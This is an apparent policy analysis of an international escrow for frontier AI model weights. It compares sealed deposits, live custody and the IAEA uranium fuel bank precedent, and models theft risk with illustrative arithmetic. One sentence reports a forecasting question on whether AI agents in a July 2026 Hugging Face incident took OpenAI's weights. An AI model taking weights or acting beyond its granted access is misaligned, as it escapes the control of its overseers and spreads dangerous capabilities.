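Several countries' intelligence services could divide the testing. SL5 calls for eight independent layers of defence. If four services each tested two layers, a dishonest service would know the weaknesses of two but still have to get through the other six. The drawback is that real attackers combine small successes against different layers, and no service would be testing for that.

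A joint exercise against the whole site would be more realistic, but each service would probably hold back its best techniques, because using a secret method in front of a rival would show the rival how to use or stop it. Joint tests might therefore show that the site could withstand routine state operations, but they would be weaker evidence that it could withstand a top-priority one. The services would have the same reason to hold back their best intelligence.

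A treaty could forbid members from spying on the custodian. Anthropic's policy contains the related idea that parties to a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If the custodian could safely rule out treaty members as thieves, it would face fewer OC5 attackers. But members would have no reliable way to check that the others were complying, so the custodian should not lower its defences because of the ban.

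Sealed storage largely avoids the problem, because each state can protect its own share of the key. France and Japan, for example, could each keep a share in their own government vault, using their own vetting, guards and counter-intelligence without revealing their methods to the other states. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a thief would have to defeat three of these systems. The custodian would still need ordinary protection for the drives.

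Live custody cannot divide protection in this way because all the readable weights are at one site. Splitting the running model among several countries would require sending huge amounts of data between them over long-distance lines that may not be secure against a state.

### Sealed deposits

A multilateral custodian could probably store sealed deposits at SL5. It would need no special AI chips and no network, and it could start with the offline methods ICANN has used since 2010. Governments already have experience guarding small secrets such as key shares. If the members agreed on a site and a set of key holders, a vault might be ready within about two years, though that is a guess. Nobody could be sure the vault would survive a billion-dollar operation until a state had tried one.

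The deposit ceremony is the hardest part to bring up to the same level because it takes place in the developer's enclave and can be only about as secure as the developer. The custodian cannot improve the developer's security, but it can keep the added risk small by bringing few people and inspecting their equipment.

The custodian could also start with models only slightly more capable than open-weight ones, so its staff could practise ceremonies and test releases before handling anything a state would spend heavily to steal.

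### Live custody

A custodian could not offer live custody of frontier models at SL5 today, and 2030 looks optimistic for a service to a dozen governments. Current AI chips lack some of the protections such a service needs, and a small buyer can do little to hurry the manufacturers. Even if the governments agreed quickly, finishing RAND's design and building a site would take time.

A smaller service might be possible a year or so earlier. It would serve a few teams of cyber defenders in isolated offices, run fixed software and accept delays, much as RAND proposes. Its host would need strong intelligence services, and the other members would have to accept that the site was much less secure against the host than against everyone else. Some close allies might agree to that, but a group that included both the United States and China almost certainly would not.

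For hospitals, banks and tax offices, which would need a gateway, the custodian could run older models at SL3 or SL4.

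## Whether guaranteed access would close other routes to proliferation

Holding a frontier model in escrow gives thieves one more place to steal it from. Escrow might still reduce proliferation if guaranteed access discouraged states from getting such models in other ways. A state that fears losing access can build its own frontier model, steal one, demand a copy on its own soil or switch to open-weight models. It would have less reason to do any of these if it trusted the escrow.

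*The Nuclear Fuel Bank*, a short 2007 essay from Georgia Tech, explains the economics of this argument for reactor fuel. A country that buys fuel abroad runs the risk that the seller will stop supplying it. A small national plant can rarely match the big exporters on price, but the country may build one anyway if that risk is high enough. A guarantee lowers the risk, so buying abroad becomes the better choice again.

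Frontier AI also has very high fixed costs. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that a leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Suppose a state pays $1 billion a year for foreign models and sees a 20 per cent chance each year of a cut-off that would cost its economy $20 billion. Its expected loss from cut-offs is $4 billion a year, which brings the expected cost of foreign models to $5 billion a year, compared with $3 billion for a national programme. If the state thought an escrow would work half the time, the expected loss would fall to $2 billion and the two options would cost the same. If it trusted the escrow any less, building its own models would still be cheaper.

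### The nuclear fuel bank

The closest precedent is a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, owned by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and the plants that produce it can also enrich uranium for bombs. The bank's founders hoped that countries with a guaranteed supply would choose not to build such plants.

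In September 2006, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel bank if governments would add $100 million. The United States gave $50 million, the European Union $32 million, and the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway the rest, according to Physics Today's *IAEA launches fuel bank for low-enriched uranium* (2017). The last uranium arrived in December 2019, 13 years after the offer. Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*, puts the stock at 90 tonnes, enough to fill the core of one large reactor or to refuel it three times. The original pledges should cover the running costs until 2036.

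Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel guarantees until 2012, sets out the bank's rules. A state can buy fuel only if its supply has been disrupted and it cannot get fuel from the market or another government. It must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material, have a clean record, and pay the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the fuel only in the affected power plant, and may not enrich it further or pass it on without the IAEA's agreement. Rauf considers these conditions stricter than any country's export controls.

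Some supplier governments also wanted a veto over each delivery. The IAEA's staff refused because a guarantee that a supplier can veto is not worth much. A weight custodian would need the same independence but would have less bargaining power. The IAEA could choose among several uranium sellers, but a particular frontier model has only one developer, whose government can insist on a veto.

### Whether the bank changed anyone's plans

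No state had asked for any of the fuel when The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported on the bank some time after it opened. NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* argues that the bank succeeds if it gives a country the confidence not to enrich uranium, even if the country never uses it. That is a fair standard for insurance, but it makes success very hard to observe.

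No state appears to have said publicly that it gave up enrichment because of the bank. The United Arab Emirates comes closest, since it ruled out enrichment and helped pay for the bank. But it adopted that policy about a decade before the bank held any uranium, and it planned to buy its fuel on the ordinary market.

The bank did not persuade Iran, the country its founders worried about most. In the 1970s Iran bought a share in Eurodif, a European enrichment company, and lent it more than $1 billion. Iran never received its share of the fuel, according to Nephew and Clawson's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (2025). Iranian officials still give this as a reason not to depend on foreigners. In May 2026 Iran had a stockpile of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, which Kazakhstan offered to take, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s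 uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). Nephew and Clawson think Iran also wants to keep the option of building a bomb, and a fuel guarantee does not address that motive.

Most other countries had little need for the bank. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) points out that they already trusted a market with several independent suppliers. The bank's three refuellings were also few compared with the more than 380 that the market provided each year.

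The bank's supporters could not make states give up enrichment in return for access, either. Several governments suspected the proposal was meant to take away their right to enrich. In January 2010 the IAEA's staff assured them that a state could use the bank and still develop its own plants. The agency's board approved the bank that December by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions.

States that have given up making nuclear fuel have often done so partly because of outside pressure. In 1976, for example, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened its wider relationship with Seoul. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, concludes from past cases that such threats are believable only if Washington is willing to risk some of its other interests. An escrow of model weights would probably need similar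 pressure to stop a determined state.

### How model weights differ from fuel

Fuel is much easier to guard than model weights. The bank's uranium is stored in 60 cylinders of about 1.5 tonnes each, so inspectors can count them and notice if one is missing. A thief would still have to enrich the uranium further for a bomb, although more than half of the enrichment work is already done. Reactors also use up their fuel. Model weights can be copied without anything going missing, and the copy works immediately and can be used indefinitely.

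The fuel bank also gives a country fuel without giving it the most dangerous technology, an enrichment plant that could make material for bombs. Releasing a sealed deposit of model weights, however, gives the beneficiary the dangerous technology itself. Live custody is closer to the fuel bank because the weights stay with the custodian. It is the better form if the main purpose of an escrow is to limit proliferation, but it would also be the hardest for a custodian to secure.

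AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce material that suppliers can withhold. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved many into China. The article also argues that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas an AI model becomes more useful gradually as it improves. A state may therefore be content with a good enough open model and not need an escrow. But a state with guaranteed access could still gain from building a slightly better model.

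Escrow is more promising than the fuel bank in one respect, because more states would have a real use for a guarantee. Most buyers of reactor fuel had never been cut off and could turn to other suppliers. Users of the newest American models had just lost access to them for nearly three weeks, and only two countries have developers near the frontier.

### What states did after the cut-off

The European Union first responded by asking for a guarantee. In late June, its most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. He mainly asked for assured access to advanced American chips and models but got nothing, according to Reiners (2026) in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*. By October, the EU and Canada were looking to work together on alternatives to American AI. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's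 America goes it alone on AI*, saw similar thinking behind Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's September visit to Europe.

This is the best evidence that guaranteed access could displace alternatives, since a large buyer wanted a guarantee, was refused, and looked elsewhere. Reiners thinks Europe's fears were overblown because Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies, but he still recommends a guarantee to calm those fears.

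Other Europeans wanted to develop models jointly. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Abecassis and colleagues had already published their plan for a joint frontier project the November before the cut-off.

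Much of the national spending was also under way before June. The European Commission presented a package of measures on technological sovereignty nine days before the American order. On 30 July it invited bids for up to seven very large AI computing sites, with up to €10 billion of public money, under a programme it had announced in February 2025. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will still depend on American permission for its hardware.

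For many countries the easiest alternative is a Chinese open-weight model. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected the cut-off to make much of the world prefer these models to American ones, at least at the margin. There is little public evidence yet of governments switching because of the June cut-off. The models were already popular because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* gives the example of researchers in Montreal who trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on 20 African languages. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that relying uncritically on such models would only replace one dependency with another.

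Europe also wants more control over where and how AI systems run. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, part of the Commission's June package, would rate systems on four levels of sovereignty. GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says the aim is to keep any supplier from having a "kill switch" over sensitive public services. Critics quoted by Nolan doubt the package is strong enough, and only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard.

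### What an escrow might have displaced

An escrow would have met some of these demands much better than others.

| Response | Main reasons for it | Could an escrow have replaced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for guaranteed access | Fear of a cut-off | Yes, if Washington had agreed to it |
| Joint frontier development | Fear of a cut-off, influence over AI, economic growth | In part |
| National models and computing sites | Industry, local languages, robotics | Hardly |
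| Chinese open-weight models | Low cost, freedom to adapt them | Only for work that needs a frontier model |
| Local control and hosting | Fear of a cut-off, protection of data | In part |

Joint frontier development matters most for proliferation, because a successful project would create another frontier model for thieves to target. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) argues that access alone gives a country no say over how developers train and oversee their models, or how fast they move. An escrow would not give it that say either, but it might draw countries that mainly wanted insurance away from a joint project. If the project needed tens of billions of dollars, it might not survive without them.

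Most national projects are too far behind the frontier to add much danger, so displacing them would do little for security. Brookings also notes that cheap Chinese models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. Open weights may therefore already deter more national frontier projects than an escrow would.

Moving a ministry from a Chinese open-weight model to an escrowed one would hardly reduce proliferation, because anyone can already download the Chinese model. It might help a little in the long run if lower demand gave Chinese developers less reason to publish their weights.

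Guaranteed access would more clearly reduce the risk of theft if it led a state to drop a demand for frontier weights on its own soil, since every local copy is another place to steal from. But hosting rules are also meant to keep data out of reach of foreign authorities, and an escrow might not do that. Lawfare distinguishes the kill switch, the power to cut off access, from the "long arm", the power of American authorities to make a US provider hand over data it holds abroad. A custodian outside American jurisdiction could offer some protection against both, though users would then have to trust the custodian's host country with their data.

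### States that would still steal or build

The states most capable of stealing a frontier model are the least likely to be offered guaranteed access to one, because Washington would hardly agree to an escrow that served China or Russia. CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that a White House official alleged Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Anthropic's models and on export-controlled chips. If that is true, a guarantee to Europe or Japan would not have prevented this. Even a guarantee to China might not have, because Moonshot wants its own product to sell.

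Lamontagne (2005) raised a similar problem with fuel guarantees, which do not work on states with hidden agendas. Both guarantees most affect the countries that were least likely to cause trouble.

A beneficiary might also steal the weights despite having guaranteed access. The escrow would provide access only if the beneficiary's normal service were cut off, and probably with monitoring and limits on use. An intelligence service that wanted a model for hacking other countries would want to use it privately and at any time. The guarantee therefore reduces the incentive to steal out of fear of losing access, but not the incentive to steal a model for espionage.

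Members may also treat the escrow as a supplement to their own programmes. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a workshop held five days after the American order, predicts that countries will combine assured access with several suppliers and some domestic capacity. Iran similarly calls its own uranium enrichment a necessary backup to the fuel it buys from Russia. A cautious government would want such a backup, particularly if the depositor might be able to block a release.

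Even with guaranteed access, members may keep developing their own models. According to the memo, these efforts are likely to concentrate on cheaper models suited to local languages and markets, which would add little to proliferation. The escrow would fail in its purpose only if members continued to develop their own frontier models.

The parties could make access conditional on not building such models, but the fuel bank's history suggests that many states would refuse. They might more readily agree not to publish the weights of any model above a certain level of hacking ability. According to Stanford FSI's memo, the United States could offer assured access in return for commitments on safety and security. However, many governments do not trust American promises, some have little to offer in exchange, and catastrophic risks rarely get much weight in discussions of AI sovereignty.

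### Wider membership and open release

Critics of multinational AI projects object that the technology will be hard to contain once many countries share it, perhaps hard enough to outweigh the benefits. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs from Urenco shows how this can happen. Abecassis and colleagues expect a group of states with different interests to find it harder than a single state to withhold technology from others. They consider this an advantage of joint development, but it would be a disadvantage if the model had dangerous hacking skills.

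Supporters reply that countries with a share in a joint project have less reason to develop a rival model and perhaps publish its weights. Preventing a single open release could make up for a considerable increase in the risk of theft, because published weights are available to everyone, while a stolen model might stay with one intelligence service. A project can also limit its membership, set security rules for its contractors and member governments, and give members encrypted pieces of the weights instead of the whole model. Supporters add that some spread of the technology is desirable because it keeps one country from monopolising powerful AI.

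The reply is more convincing for a joint project than for an escrow. A joint project gives its members' engineers and companies a frontier model to work on. Under an escrow they would have no such work, so they would still have reasons to start their own projects. Neither arrangement would do much about the main source of powerful open models, because the Chinese laboratories that Rohozinski describes as the world's dominant publishers of open weights would not be members.

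An escrow might still prevent an open release if it displaced a joint project that would have published its model. Abecassis and colleagues let the founding members decide whether to license their models, run them centrally or release them openly.

The objection about containment is also weaker for an escrow than for a joint project. Urenco's partners had to share centrifuge designs because they were developing the machines together. Members of an escrow would not need to learn how to train a frontier model, and under live custody they would never receive the weights. Adding a member to a live service would mainly add people who could misuse or distil the model, whereas adding one to a sealed deposit could eventually give another government a full copy.

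## Comparing total risk with and without escrow

An escrowed copy gives thieves one more place to steal a frontier model from, but a guaranteed supply might remove other copies or some of the reasons for theft. Simple arithmetic can show how much these effects must reduce risk to offset the risk from the extra copy. All the probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

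Suppose that in any year thieves have a 0.10 chance of taking a model from its developer and a 0.02 chance of taking it from the custodian, and that the two chances are independent. Both copies stay safe with probability 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882, so the chance of at least one theft is 0.118, compared with 0.10 without escrow. An extra copy that replaces nothing adds risk unless the custodian is perfect, and even then the total stays at 0.10.

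Most of the total risk comes from the developer's copy. Halving the developer's risk would lower the total to 0.069, while making the custodian perfectly secure would lower it only to 0.10. A government concerned only with theft would therefore spend on the developer's security first.

### When escrow replaces other copies

Now suppose that three states would otherwise keep their own copies of the model, each with a 0.05 chance of theft a year. Without escrow, the chance of at least one theft is

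1 − 0.90 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.228.

If all three states accept escrow instead, the total falls to 0.118. Escrow would still reduce the total with a much less secure custodian, as long as the custodian's own chance of theft stayed below 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.143. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a central American project without enough caution and security could do more damage than the status quo. Similarly, a custodian with a risk above 0.143 would make the total risk higher than it is without escrow.

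The three states might join the escrow but keep their copies, which would raise the total risk to 0.244. But success would lower the risk by far more than failure would raise it, so escrow would be worth trying if it had more than about a 12 per cent chance of persuading all three states to give up their copies.

This result is limited because it counts only copies that the states would really have obtained without escrow. If Washington would have refused them the weights, escrow replaces no copies and the comparison is again between 0.118 and 0.10. A sealed deposit may also only postpone the problem. After a release, all three states have the weights and the custodian still has its copy, so the total is 0.244, which is worse than having no escrow. Live custody avoids this because the weights stay at one site.

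### The general condition

Escrow may also change how hard states try to steal a model and whether they build one of their own. Let *d* be the yearly chance of a theft from the developer, *c* the chance of a theft from the custodian, and *s* the chance of a theft from each of the *m* state copies that escrow would replace. Let *b* be the chance that fear of a cut-off leads somebody to build another frontier model and that thieves then take it. A prime marks the value of *d* or *b* once the escrow exists. Escrow lowers the total risk if

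(1 − *d*′)(1 − *b*′)(1 − *c*) > (1 − *d*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)ᵐ.

When all the risks are small, this is roughly

*c* < *ms* + (*d* − *d*′) + (*b* − *b*′).

The custodian's risk must therefore be smaller than the sum of the risk from the copies it replaces, any fall in the risk at the developer, and any fall in the risk from new models. If escrow doesn't change the risk at the developer, *d* cancels out. Governments could then make the comparison without information on how well developers guard their weights, which they mostly lack.

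If escrow replaces no copies and stops nobody from building a model, it has to discourage enough theft from the developer to offset the risk the custodian adds. If the custodian's risk is 0.02, the developer's would have to fall from 0.10 to about 0.082, so escrow would have to prevent nearly one theft in five. That looks difficult, because the states most able to steal a model would probably not be members, and an ordinary escrow would offer nonmembers nothing. Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project would offer them cheap, restricted access and a share of the profits, provided that they stop training frontier models and do not attack members.

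Escrow could also raise the risk of theft from the developer. Each deposit brings the custodian's staff and equipment into the developer's enclave, and a spy among the staff might learn something useful for a later break-in.

The chance that a group of states builds its own model is not negligible. Abecassis and colleagues think that Europe and similar powers could pool enough computing power for a frontier model within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. If there were a 50 per cent chance of such a project without escrow, and its model had the same 0.10 risk of theft as any other developer's, escrow would have to cut the chance of the project to about 31 per cent to offset a custodian's 0.02 risk of theft. The theft of training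 methods would be equally likely with or without escrow.

### Four models in one vault

Pooling models in one vault slightly raises the chance of losing at least one, but greatly raises the chance of losing them all. Suppose four developers each have a 0.10 annual risk of theft. The chance that thieves take at least one of the four models in a year is 1 − 0.90⁴, or about 0.344. If all four models are also stored in one vault with a 0.02 annual risk, that chance rises to 0.357. But the chance of losing all four in the same year rises from 0.0001 to about 0.020, because one successful theft from the vault is enough.

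| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least one model | Chance of losing all four | Average number lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers alone | 0.344 | 0.0001 | 0.40 |
| One shared vault | 0.357 | 0.020 | 0.47 |
| A separate vault for each model | 0.395 | 0.0002 | 0.47 |

The shared vault and the separate vaults lose the same number of models on average, but the shared vault loses them together in rare disasters, while the separate vaults lose them one at a time.

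The table favors the separate vaults by assuming that the members can afford four sites as secure as the single one. Bunn (2006) points out in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* that a government with fewer sites to defend can secure them better for less money. If dividing the budget by four doubled each vault's risk to 0.04, the chance of losing at least one model would be 0.443.

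The table also favors the shared vault by assuming that pooling attracts no extra thieves. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the same trade-off for AI development. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it might provoke more serious attacks, and sooner. The note does not conclude whether theft would become more or less likely. If a shared vault drew three times as many attempts as in the example, its risk and the chance of losing all four models would both be nearly 0.06.

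The case for a central vault is weaker than the case for a central project. A central project would replace the separate projects and their copies of the weights, but a vault leaves four developers holding the same weights as before.

### Whether losing all four at once is worse

A thief who already has one model gains less from others of the same generation. Bunn similarly argues that a nuclear site with enough material for a thousand bombs poses little more risk than one with enough for ten. Four separate thefts may even be worse than one theft of four models, if a different thief ends up with a frontier model each time.

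On the other hand, if only one model is stolen, organisations that rely on it can switch to another while the thief searches it for weaknesses. After a theft of all four, the thief would have the weights of every closed model they could switch to. A rival government would also gain the capabilities of all four models, including any in which one developer was ahead of the others. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Keeping those models in a shared vault would create a single point of failure for all of them.

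If the first model stolen in a year causes 1 unit of harm and each further model causes 0.2, a rough calculation puts the expected harm at about 0.36 units a year with developers alone, 0.38 with a shared vault and 0.41 with separate vaults. A shared vault is therefore better than separate vaults, unless losing all four models together adds more than about 1.5 units of harm.

For hacking, the extra harm is probably smaller than that, because one model with the best hacking skills gives an intelligence service most of what it wants. If the main fear is that a rival will erase a whole country's lead in AI, the extra harm could easily be larger. Members who disagree about which danger matters more will disagree about pooling, even if they agree on the probabilities.

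### Where the arithmetic misleads

The calculations so far give every site a fixed risk, so each new site raises the total. Bunn criticises earlier models of nuclear theft for this assumption. In his own model, a few groups make a limited number of attempts and tend to choose the site with the weakest security. Suppose there is one serious attempt a year, with a 0.10 chance of success against the developer and 0.02 against the custodian. A well-informed thief would choose the developer, and escrow would add no risk. If the chance of success against the custodian were 0.15 instead, the thief would switch and the total risk would rise to 0.15, compared with 0.235 under the fixed-risk method.

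Bunn adds that choosing between such structures usually creates far more uncertainty than choosing the numbers to put into them. Fixed risks are probably more accurate for weights, because several intelligence services can attack different sites in the same year, and one service's theft leaves the weights in place for the next to steal. Bunn's version fits criminals better, since a gang may have the money for only one attempt.

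His version also shows when pooling would draw thieves away from developers. If both operations cost the same and a thief is five times as likely to succeed at the developer, the thief will prefer the vault only when its contents are worth more than five times as much as one model. Six equally valuable models would be enough. If each model after the first added only a fifth as much value, the vault would need more than 21. Bunn warns, however, that determined adversaries may respond to better security by recruiting more people and improving their methods, so a custodian might have to keep strengthening its security to hold its figure at 0.02.

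Whether the thefts are independent has little effect on the risk to a single model. With risks of 0.10 and 0.02, the chance of at least one theft must lie between 0.10 and 0.12, however closely the two thefts are linked. Independence has a much larger effect on the chance of losing all four models. Suppose there is a further 0.01 chance each year that thieves find a flaw in some product that all four developers use. A shared vault then raises the chance of losing all four from about 0.010 to 0.030, a threefold increase rather than the two-hundredfold increase in the earlier figures.

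Shared flaws would also remove much of the benefit of separate vaults. If half of each vault's 0.02 risk came from a flaw common to all four, the chance of losing everything would be about 0.010, still half the chance with a single vault. To avoid this, the vaults, like the key holders, would need different suppliers.

Nobody can measure the probabilities. Bunn reports that informed observers put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on a major city within ten years anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent, even after decades of work in that field. There is hardly any basis for estimating the chance of model theft. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people gave a combined 7 per cent chance that somebody would confirm before 2027 that the AI agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident had taken OpenAI's weights. Even a good forecast on that question would give the chance of confirmation rather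 than the chance that a theft took place.

A custodian should allow for the possibility that its site has a serious weakness it has not found. If it is 80 per cent confident that its risk is 0.02 but sees a 20 per cent chance that the risk is 0.30, its average risk is 0.076, nearly four times the 0.02 estimate. That is still below the break-even point of 0.143 in the example with three state copies, but an escrow that displaced only one copy would then increase total risk.

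The calculation also treats all thefts as equally harmful. *AI Security Priorities* describes two different outcomes of theft. A rival state could erase what may be years of technological advantage, or someone could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model widely. Bengio and colleagues note that thieves lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that developers have for deploying a model safely. In the example, an average of 0.15 thefts a year occur from the three state copies and 0.02 from the custodian. Escrow therefore increases expected harm if the average theft from the custodian does more than 7.5 times as much harm as the average theft from a state copy.

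A ratio that high is possible but unlikely. Forethought expects stronger security to be better at keeping out weaker thieves than China, which has more resources and more motive. Anyone who broke into a very secure vault would therefore probably be a major power that could make good use of the model. But a major power would also have reason to keep the model to itself, while a careless beneficiary might let its copy leak to everyone.

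An escrow can cause harm in ways other than theft. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert list seven kinds of risk from giving outside testers access to closed models. Besides theft, these include rebuilding a model's capabilities from what it reveals, tampering with it, and keeping access after permission has ended. A sealed deposit avoids most of these risks until release, but live custody does not.

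Finally, the total risk depends on how long the weights are exposed. If a model is valuable to a thief for only six months, the chance of theft from the developer in that time is about 0.05, not the yearly 0.10. But developers keep releasing new models, so the arrangement as a whole stays at risk. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is about 41 per cent with the developer alone and 47 per cent with escrow.

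Live custody is much less risky if the model stays sealed between cut-offs. If running the model carried a yearly risk of 0.12 but cut-offs lasted only one month a year, the custodian's total risk would be about 0.03. A service that ran all year would carry the full 0.12, which is close to the break-even point even with three copies displaced.

### Ranking the alternatives

The table applies the same illustrative numbers to other ways of protecting states from a cut-off. There are four developers with one model each and three states that want protection. The figures for escrow apply before any release.

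| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a given model spreads | Chance that all four spread | What a state has during a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers alone | 0.100 | 0.0001 | Other suppliers and open models |
| Chips in escrow, with no frontier weights on them | 0.100 | 0.0001 | Chips, if the host seizes them |
| A separate vault for each model | 0.118 | 0.0002 | Current models |
| Delayed deposits in one vault | 0.118, with less harm | 0.020, with less harm | Slightly older models |
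| Current models in one vault | 0.118 | 0.020 | Current models |
| Keys-only escrow | About 0.118 | About 0.020 | Current models |
| Hosting in three allied data centres | 0.228 | 0.143 | Current models, already running |
| Open release | 1 | 1 | Current models, for anyone with chips |

Leaving the weights with developers gives the lowest risk of theft, as long as the states do not react by stealing weights or building their own models. The states could still prepare for a cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to store open weights at home and to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. Losing one supplier would then reduce what they could do but would not stop them. For most countries, however, the second producer country would have to be China, and some governments would not accept a Chinese supplier for sensitive work.

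Chip escrow works quite differently from weight escrow. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its commitments, the host could seize or destroy the chips, which would be a real loss, unlike the forfeiture of deposited weights. The proposal is meant to reassure rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the same collateral could back a promise not to cut off access.

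Patell and Guest see difficulties in deciding when the pledge should end and how large it should be. If the chips came home on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to break its promise. Leaving the chips abroad indefinitely solves this, and the United States can accept that more easily because it can still use them. The size is harder to settle because a number of chips that seems enormous today might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. Patell and Guest suggest that the pledge could grow with the American economy.

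Pledging chips adds no risk of theft only if the United States keeps frontier weights off them. If it ran a current model on them, the host country would have readable weights on its soil. If the risk of theft at that site were 0.05, the overall chance of a theft would rise to 0.145, higher than with escrowed weights. Because the chips would come without a closed model, a host that seized them could run only open models. Chip escrow is therefore better at discouraging a cut-off than at replacing what a state loses in one.

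Delayed deposit is the form of weight escrow that reduces the danger with the least sacrifice. Suppose a model's value to a thief falls linearly to zero over six months. If the developer waits three months before depositing it, the model has half its original value when the custodian receives it and stays valuable for half as long, so the expected harm from the custodian's copy falls by three-quarters. The beneficiaries would usually have a model only one generation old, though that would not have helped in June 2026.

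Keys-only escrow has about the same risk of theft as a sealed vault, because most of the risk in both comes from the deposit ceremony. But without a vault, the key is the only barrier for a thief who can access one of the encrypted files.

Allied data centres offer the best protection against a cut-off, because the models are already running on the states' own territory, but they carry a much higher risk of theft than escrow. Even if all three sites followed RAND's SL5 design and had a risk of 0.02 each, the chance of losing a given model would still be 0.153. With ordinary security, the chance of losing all four models would be 0.143, because each site would hold every model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that an inspector checking how states use a model has to monitor every site that runs it, which is another reason to keep weights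 in a few places.

Open release ranks last for a model with dangerous skills, because the model is certain to spread. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* explains, other people can then remove its safeguards, combine it with other models or build it into an autonomous agent, without the developer's help or knowledge. Open release also allows independent auditing and local adaptation, and reduces dependence on a few companies. For an old model that open ones have overtaken, publishing the weights would protect every state that has the chips to run it, at a fraction of the cost of a vault.
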